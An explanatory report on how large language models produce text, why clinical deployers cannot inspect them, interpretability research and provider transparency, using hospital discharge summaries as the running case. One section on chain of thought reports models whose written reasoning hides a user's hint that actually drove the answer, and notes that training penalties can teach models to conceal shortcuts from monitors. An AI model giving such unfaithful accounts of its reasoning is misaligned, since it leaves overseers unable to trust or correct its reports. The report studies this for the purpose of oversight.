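# The opacity of large language models in high-stakes use, and how to keep assuring their accuracy over time

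## How a language model produces answers, and what assuring their accuracy involves

A large language model, such as the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Hospitals, law firms, banks and manufacturers use these models to summarise records, draft documents and answer questions. Some of these uses are high-stakes, meaning that a wrong answer can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, rights or finances. The people who rely on the output usually cannot find out why the model produced it, a problem called opacity. The company that runs the model can also change it without telling them. Assuring accuracy under these conditions means collecting evidence, for as long as the model is in use, that its outputs are right often enough for their purpose.

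### From tokens to text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. For example, a model might be drafting a summary of a patient's notes that include the line "The scan showed moderate aortic stenosis" (a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart). After writing "The scan showed", the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, with higher scores for more likely continuations.

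The model computes the scores from the text so far and its parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. During training, a program runs the model over very large amounts of text, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that this token would score higher next time. Developers usually then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. Nobody writes a rule about heart valves into the model at any stage. After training, the parameters stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

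A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, work through the case of four candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their own example concerns a customer's refund, but the same scores serve for the four words that might describe the valve. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the four scores add up to about 19.13, of which "moderate" contributes 12.18, so its probability is 63.7%. Other temperatures reshape the distribution without touching the scores:

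| Temperature | "moderate" | "severe" | "mild" | "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Software that always takes the most probable token would write "moderate" every time. Software that draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, would write "severe" in about one run in five from the same notes at a temperature of 1. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so most software takes the most probable token at that setting. The 63.7% is the model's probability that "moderate" comes next in a text like this, not the probability that this patient's valve is moderately narrowed. Some providers return the logarithm of this probability, called the log probability, along with the text.

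The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of only twenty tokens, so nobody can approve a model by checking everything it might write.

### The model, the service and the application

A doctor's drafting tool has three layers, though the doctor sees a single product. The bottom layer is the model itself, which consists of the parameters and the calculation that uses them. The middle layer is the service operated by the provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The service includes a system prompt (standing instructions that go to the model ahead of the user's text), settings such as the temperature, routing that determines which machine handles each request, and the hardware. Customers reach the service through an endpoint,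 the network address at which the provider serves a named model. The top layer is the application of the deployer, the organisation that builds the model into its own work. The application determines which records and instructions go to the model and what happens to the text it produces.

In practice several companies may share these layers. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, evaluated a tool that drafts discharge summaries at a Dutch academic hospital. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Microsoft ran the service. Epic Systems, which makes the hospital's record software, supplied the application, chose the model and wrote the prompt. The researchers could not substitute another model, and Epic does not disclose the prompt's exact wording. The tool passed clinical notes to the model, which received laboratory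 results, vital signs and imaging findings only if a clinician had mentioned them in a note. A summary could therefore lack an important blood result even if the model had accurately summarised everything it received. A reader could not tell whether the model had omitted the result or never received it, and testing GPT-4o on its own would not have revealed the gap.

### Why the same input can give different answers

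Non-determinism means that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an intentional source, sampling, from an unintentional one, numerical differences between runs. Setting the temperature to zero turns off sampling, but the numerical differences remain.

To save money, providers process many customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the shape of the matrices that the chips multiply, and the software chooses an order of addition to suit that shape. The order matters because computers round. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum of work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰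 first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. Inside a language model the discrepancies are far smaller and usually have no visible effect. But when two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny discrepancy can change which one ranks first, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from a different text.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens. They had a small open model make 32,640 next-token choices, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%. It never changed when they reran the texts alone, so the batch was responsible. All 62 changes fell among the 4.3% of choices where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. (The gap in the valve example is 1.15, much too wide for such a change.) Even a low rate matters in a long answer, which contains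 many choices. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, without the remedy they were studying, 53.8% of answers differed in at least one token between the solo and batched runs. Many of these differences would be harmless changes of wording.

A tester can also miss the effect. In one of their models it vanished for texts of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the scores at more than half of the steps. A deployer who runs a few documents twice and gets identical results has therefore learned little about documents of other lengths. The deployer also cannot keep the batch size constant, because it depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), considers this varying load the primary reason that nearly all endpoints are non-deterministic. Successive requests may also go to different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly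 sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the returned log probabilities fluctuated around their averages.

When sampling is on, the two sources combine. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which compared several models and types of chip, found that numerical variation has a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and a negligible one near 0 or 1. Numerical variation therefore most affects the choice of words when no candidate is clearly the most likely.

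In their clinical evaluation, Mehri and colleagues set the temperature to zero, generated each summary once and described the result as a single deterministic output. That description is too strong for a hosted service. They did not try a second run, which might have produced somewhat different summaries. Even identical summaries would not have shown that the system was accurate, because it could write "severe" for the patient with moderate stenosis on every run.

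### What counts as an accurate answer

On a multiple-choice test, accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right. A discharge summary has no answer key, so evaluators have to define what counts as an error, grade how serious it is and choose who will judge the outputs before they can state an error rate. The error rate is the share of outputs that contain an error of the defined kind.

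In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) did this for notes that a model wrote from transcripts of medical consultations. They counted a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. Either error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. Two doctors judged every sentence, and a senior clinician with more than twenty years' experience settled their disagreements. The team also graded the possible harm, from minor upset to death or permanent incapacity, and raised an error by one grade if it could affect several patients.

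A single wrong word in an AI summary could push a doctor towards the wrong treatment. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of ten physicians' comments on AI summaries, records one that described a patient's aortic stenosis as "severe" when it was "moderate". However, the physicians complained more often about missing or confusing information than about invented facts. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

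Simple counts can also mislead. For *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), physicians in San Francisco reviewed 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from a model. The model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors each and the doctors' 1.82, but only one of the model's summaries, and none of the doctors', was rated as potentially causing permanent harm. The analysis dates from July 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. Still, "2.91 errors per summary" and "one dangerous summary in a hundred" both fairly describe the same texts, and a hospital told only the first would view the tool very differently from one told only the second.

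The definition of an error also has to fit the document. A statement that goes beyond the record is suspect in a letter to another doctor, but may be a necessary explanation in a text for patients. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, which concerns plain-language documents for people with cancer, argues against counting every addition to the source as an error, because that would penalise the explanations patients need.

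Even with good definitions, reviewers need a ground truth, the answer they accept as correct and judge the output against. Reviewers may disagree about what it is. In the Dutch study, two clinicians independently judged whether they would trust each summary for routine use, and they disagreed on 34 of the 292 AI summaries (11.6%). Ground truth may also be missing. The same clinicians did not have the full patient record, so they could have missed a plausible but wrong dose, which weakens their finding of no hallucinations. The record itself can be wrong, and the San Francisco figures show that a doctor's own summary can contain errors too. Sometimes the correct answer becomes clear only later. If a summary leaves out an instruction to stop a blood-thinning drug, the omission might not be noticed until the patient returns with a bleed.

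### Approval at one moment, assurance over time

Organisations have traditionally tested software, approved it and put it to work. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology explain why that is not enough for AI systems. Testing before release mostly happens in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and a non-deterministic system may behave differently under identical conditions. They want systems to be measured after release too, to confirm that they still work as intended and to detect unforeseen outputs and consequences.

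The Dutch evaluation was careful but has the limits of any one-off test. It covered only 292 of the 1,065 discharges from a single week in April 2025. It judged the model's unedited text, whereas the hospital's live system now gives clinicians an editable draft that they must review, so the quality of the final document depends partly on how well they review it. Since the evaluation, the provider could have replaced the model, a department could have changed how it writes notes, or new treatment guidelines could have made once-correct advice wrong. Such changes are drift when they alter how often the system is right. Mehri and colleagues call for continuous monitoring because clinicians may miss errors.

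How to assure a model's accuracy over time is much less settled. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said at the institute's workshops, and others complained that they could not see into the models they depended on. These complaints raise three questions. Why can't someone inspect the model and establish that it is reliable? If inspection fails, how can a deployer monitor its accuracy from the outside? And how much monitoring does a particular use need, given its criticality? Criticality means the harm an error could do and how directly the output leads to that harm.

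A hypothetical hospital uses a hosted model to draft 10,000 discharge summaries a month. Each week, its clinicians fully review a random audit sample of 100 drafts. At first, 2% of all drafts, or about 200 a month, contain a serious error, meaning one that could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. The audit covers roughly 430 drafts a month, so it should find eight or nine of the flawed ones. This lets the hospital estimate how often the model makes serious errors, but it leaves more than 190 flawed drafts a month for the doctors who sign the summaries to catch.

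## Why the inner workings of a large model cannot be fully inspected

In 2004 the philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity to describe computer simulations in which most of the steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification". The computer carries out more steps than a person can follow. In 2016 Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity: a company or state may keep a system secret, the people looking at it may lack the expertise to understand it, or it may be too large and complex for anyone to understand.

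Large language models are so large and complex that they remain opaque even to experts with full access. Some companies publish every parameter of their models, but specialists who have studied these files for years still cannot say in general why such a model gives one answer and not another. Some other programs are opaque only because they are secret, and publishing them would make them possible to understand. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), which reviews the literature on opacity, mentions COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. Outsiders cannot examine COMPAS because it is proprietary, but its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand.

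Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two ways a system can be opaque. It may be opaque in practice, because even a competent person cannot work through all its connections. Developers make this worse by retraining models every few weeks or months, which may leave no time for a full review before the next version arrives. A system may also be opaque in principle, for example because nobody can identify what its layers mean or how they relate to the task. Wood and Rebera think virtually all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Few would dispute the practical obstacle, but as of late 2026 researchers disagree sharply about how much of a model's interior has a meaning people can identify.

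### Why reading the parameters does not give reasons

Suppose the hospital had its model's parameters and wanted to know why a draft described a patient's aortic stenosis as "severe" when the notes said "moderate". In a conventional program, a programmer could search for the instruction that handles the severity of valve disease. A language model has no such instruction, only its parameters and a fairly short program that multiplies and adds them. The same program runs whether the output is a discharge summary or a poem. According to *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), by the AI company Anthropic, researchers understand "the math of the trained network exactly" but not why it results in the behaviour people see.

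Most of the arithmetic happens in two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, so that a word in the patient's notes can affect a word in the summary. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately with units called neurons. A neuron combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by this activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use.

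According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a 2025 summary of Anthropic's research, a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes. Redoing ten billion of them at one a second would take a person about 317 years. That person would then know that "severe" scored higher than "moderate" because certain products added up to a larger sum, but the hospital wants an answer in terms of the scan, the notes and the valve.

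To interpret the numbers inside a model, researchers have to work out what its neurons represent. Early attempts were discouraging. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, the theory that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. A model might then have no single neuron for aortic stenosis, and the activation of any one neuron would mean little without the others.

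Facts are also spread across a model's neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. The hospital therefore could not find and correct a drug's maximum dose in the model as it could in a database.

Even a perfect list of what every component means might not make the parameters readable. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that components communicate through a shared channel too narrow to keep all their signals apart, so a large parameter may connect two components that never interact on real text. A reader could mistake this connection for a rule, although it is irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour. Nobody had yet been able to point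 to specific examples of these misleading connections in a trained language model, so the researchers trained a single-layer model to study them, whereas commercial models have dozens of layers.

### The dispute over single neurons

In 2023, interpreting a model one neuron at a time looked close to hopeless. Anthropic researchers scored how well people could interpret the neurons of a small model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly. They trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first model's activity as a larger set of "features", each ideally representing one concept.

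Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had given up on neurons too soon. From preliminary audits of an open language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata blames the earlier pessimism on faulty model designs and weak tools. Ordinary improvements to the design of an old image model, with no change to its size or training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%.

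On this view, many neurons seem to do unrelated jobs only because a single concept has broadened. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure depends on how closely related two jobs must be to count as one, and on how weak an activation the auditor counts. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

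Other work supports parts of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an open model activates for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it, so a fact can be spread across them and still be readable.

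*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study from Goodfire, used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in most of the model's MLP layers, its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. The weak activations might also matter a good deal for rare words, such as drug names, even though the average loss rose only slightly.

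The pseudonymous researchers of inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied in late November with measurements of 23 open models. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
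|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The reply does not refute the 90% estimate, which reportedly has yet to be tested. Even a neuron with a clear meaning can be one of 286,000 that matter for a single token. At that rate, a 500-token summary would involve about 143 million activations. Readable neurons would be a real advance for a hospital that wants to know why a draft is wrong, but somebody would still have to explain how they combined.

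### Tracing one answer: 36 + 59

Anthropic's researchers developed a method for tracing such combinations and applied it to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between one prompt and one token of output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings, with the sum 36 + 59 as one example.

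The researchers first trained a 30-million-feature substitute for the model's MLP layers to reproduce the layers' output while using few features at a time. They then gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and recorded which features were active. In the diagram, they represented whatever the features failed to reproduce as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

Next, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to the features after it. If *a*ₛ is the activation of an earlier feature *s*, and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of its connection to a later feature *t* on this prompt, the contribution *A*ₛₜ and the later feature's total input *h*ₜ are

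$$A_{st} = a_s\,w_{st}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{st}$$

The contributions of earlier features add up exactly to the total, so the researchers can see which features mattered most. They hold the attention layers fixed to make the sum work, so the diagram shows what information moved from one position in the text to another, but not why.

A full graph can contain millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program removes the parts with little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. That often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group related features by hand and label each group. To label the features for addition, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

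The finished graph has two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds the last digit. One of its features acts like an entry in a memorised addition table, responding when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

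A graph describes the substitute, so the researchers have to check it against the original model. They found that the feature for 6 and 9 is also active when the model has to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The last digit changed as expected from the graph, which is strong evidence that the model uses this feature to add.

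The researchers also asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in school. The graph contained the same two routes as before and no sign of this procedure. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through a separate process.

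The method also gave a plausible account of how the model handled a simple medical case. The model had to suggest another symptom to check for in a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen. It suggested visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active although the word did not appear in the prompt. Suppressing them made decreased appetite the model's most likely suggestion, which fits a disorder of the bile system, the other diagnosis represented in the graph.

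In a less clear case, the model proposed asking a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing heart failure with a blocked coronary artery as possible diagnoses or had reached a sensible question in some other way. They warn that such studies do not justify trusting models' medical answers without a human expert.

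By their own estimate, the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. For a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest substitute produced the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones.

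### Whether written reasoning opens the box

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. A doctor could read this reasoning and check each step. Unlike an explanation that a model gives afterwards, the reasoning can affect the answer because it comes first. But it may leave out something else that affected the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found one such omission. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the result of a calculation that involved the cosine of 23,423, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model could not easily compute the cosine, and the graph showed that it worked backwards from the user's answer. The next step was to multiply by 5, so the model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which would lead to 4. Its written reasoning looked like an orderly calculation and did not mention the hint's influence. When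 the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how common such omissions are in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that an expert favoured the answer and a copy of the answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of honesty.

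A patient's record contains many hints that a model could use without acknowledging them. If the word "severe" appeared by mistake in a referral letter, a model could copy it and then cite the scan as its reason. A clinician who read only the model's reasoning would not find the source of the mistake, but one who compared the draft with the scan report would.

These two models are now old, but there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Penalizing a model during training for shortcuts that appear in its written reasoning can make the problem worse, because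 the model can learn to keep taking them without mentioning them.

### What inspection can do for accuracy

Inspection is most useful after somebody has found an error. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper he did not write. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name a paper. The graphs suggested that features for "can't answer" are active by default in conversations, and that features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to weaken this default, although the model lacked the fact it needed. When the researchers suppressed the features for familiar names, the model declined to answer.

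An explanation like this can suggest tests. If a familiar name can make a model answer when it would otherwise decline, the model should invent facts more often about obscure details of well-known subjects. A hospital could test its own model with questions about rare interactions of common drugs, and compare the results with those for drugs that rarely appear in the model's training data. The explanation is only a starting point, because it comes from one model and is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal activity to get clear effects, and some interventions did not work as expected.

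Inspection can also show whether a repair has worked. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Similarly, if a provider trains a model to stop giving an outdated dose, the old dose might return when a question is worded differently. For routine detection, however, simpler tools often work better. In the same study, classifiers trained on labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than neurons did.

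Two leading teams have moved towards such practical uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now concentrates on work that can improve safety soon, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

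No current method of inspecting a model can certify its error rate. An attribution graph explains one token of one answer. If the hypothetical hospital's drafts average 500 tokens, its 10,000 drafts a month contain 5 million tokens. The method would explain perhaps a quarter of those satisfactorily if it did as well on clinical notes as on the researchers' prompts. Even if the hospital learned exactly why the model wrongly wrote "severe" in one draft, it wouldn't know how many other drafts contained the same mistake, because that depends on how often similar notes occur in its records. An accurate trace of the model would also miss any error that began outside it, such as a blood result the application never passed on.

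Explanations of a model's inner workings can be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Several popular interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is. Checks like the one on the journal's year of publication begin to do this, but they confirm one mechanism at a time.

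All these methods also require access to the model's parameters or internal activity, and most of the recent work on neurons used open models. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the new techniques would work on those companies' unpublished designs. A hospital that rents its model through an endpoint cannot find out, because the provider does not share the parameters.

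## What providers withhold, and how a service changes under the same name

A hospital that rents a model lacks more than its parameters. The provider usually keeps back many of the facts that would help the hospital predict when the model will be wrong, and it can change the service without changing the name. A deployer often cannot find out:

- what text the provider trained the model on, and so how well it covered the hospital's language, specialties and drug names
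- whether the endpoint serves the full model or a compressed copy (providers can save money by storing parameters with fewer digits, a practice called quantization, which may cost some accuracy)
- the wording of any system prompt that the provider or the application's vendor adds
- which kind of machine handled a request, and whether routing has changed
- the log probabilities, if the provider returns only text
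- the results of the provider's internal tests, beyond those it chooses to publish

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies publish about their models. This third edition of the index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored the main models of 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

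The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on their own practices, and the team used an AI agent to help search for public information on six others. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Company and model | Score out of 100 | Published rules for versions and retirement |
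|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | Yes |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Yes |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | No |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | Yes |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | No |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | Yes |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | No |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | No |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | No |

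The companies' average score was 40.69. They scored worst on the properties of their training data, where eight of the 13 earned no points. General descriptions were not enough to earn a point. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI described o3's data as a mixture of public internet text, material from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. It received no point for its methods of acquiring data, because readers still could not tell from that description what data the model was trained on.

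Test results were easier to find. Twelve companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model that has seen a medical exam may score well on it from memory, so a hospital cannot take a published exam score as evidence of how the model handles new patients.

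The average had been 58 in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the change a decline in transparency. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers made many indicators stricter, kept only nine of the 100 unchanged, and scored a different set of companies. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025, and some withdrew information they had given before. In 2024 Amazon promised to notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to move. A year later it disclosed no such rules for its Nova models, although its cloud service still labels each model with a stage in its life cycle.

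A low score also partly reflects how much effort a company put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. The share that agreed to write one fell from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The index covers only public information, so a large customer might learn more under a contract.

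Providers that publish a model's parameters can still withhold other information. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all published theirs and scored below the average. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. However, if a hospital runs such a model on its own machines, nobody else can change the parameters, which is an important advantage.

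### The reasons for secrecy

Providers mostly cite trade secrets to explain what they withhold. Anthropic said for each of 27 indicators that it withheld the information to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google argued that the amount of computing used in training, combined with details of the model's design and data, could help competitors reconstruct its methods.

Google also cites security, arguing that details of a model's design could help attackers find weaknesses, and that details of its training data could help them plant false or harmful text in future data. Wan and colleagues accept that security can involve difficult trade-offs, but note that eight companies, including Google and Anthropic, disclosed how they protect their models from theft, and that this caused no apparent harm.

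IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more. But IBM estimates that its Granite 3 model cost about $10 million to build, and a company that has spent much more to lead the market has more to lose if its disclosures help rivals. Commercial pressure can also encourage disclosure. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers ask more questions because they take on some of the model's risks.

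User privacy is a good reason not to publish conversations, which may contain medical records. It can also prevent the provider's own engineers from reading them, which makes faults harder to find. None of these reasons justifies much secrecy about the dates of changes, because a provider can announce when it replaced a model without revealing how it trained the new one.

### What can change while the name stays the same

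The accuracy of the hospital's drafts could change for several reasons, and some have nothing to do with the provider:

| What changes | Who or what causes it | Possible effect on discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The provider trains the model further or replaces it | Drafts become shorter and omit test results |
| Settings | The provider or vendor reduces how much the model reasons before answering | The model misses a conflict between two notes |
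| System prompt | The provider or vendor adds a length limit | Instructions about medicines disappear |
| Software or hardware | An update introduces a fault | A few drafts contain wrong or garbled words |
| Available versions | The provider retires a model | The hospital has to move to one it has not tested |
| Inputs | Staff adopt a new template, or the mix of patients changes | The model overlooks a result in an unfamiliar place |
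| Facts | Medical guidance changes | A dose that used to be correct becomes wrong |

A pinned version is a dated model name that the provider offers as unchanging. It protects the hospital from new parameters until the provider retires it, but offers little protection against the other changes.

Even if a model doesn't change, it can become less accurate when its work gets harder. Suppose it makes serious errors in 1% of drafts for routine stays and 6% of drafts for complicated ones. If 80% of stays are routine, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%, the hypothetical hospital's starting rate. If the hospital then opens a new unit and complicated stays rise from 20% to 40%, the overall rate becomes 3%, and the hospital would have about 300 seriously flawed drafts a month instead of 200.

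Changes in the facts are harder to spot, because a test with an old answer key would go on marking an outdated dose correct.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known early study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, both now long out of date. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself, fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The result seemed to confirm what many users already suspected, that the model was getting worse.

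However, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested both versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the two versions were equally bad at the task and that only the usual guess had changed.

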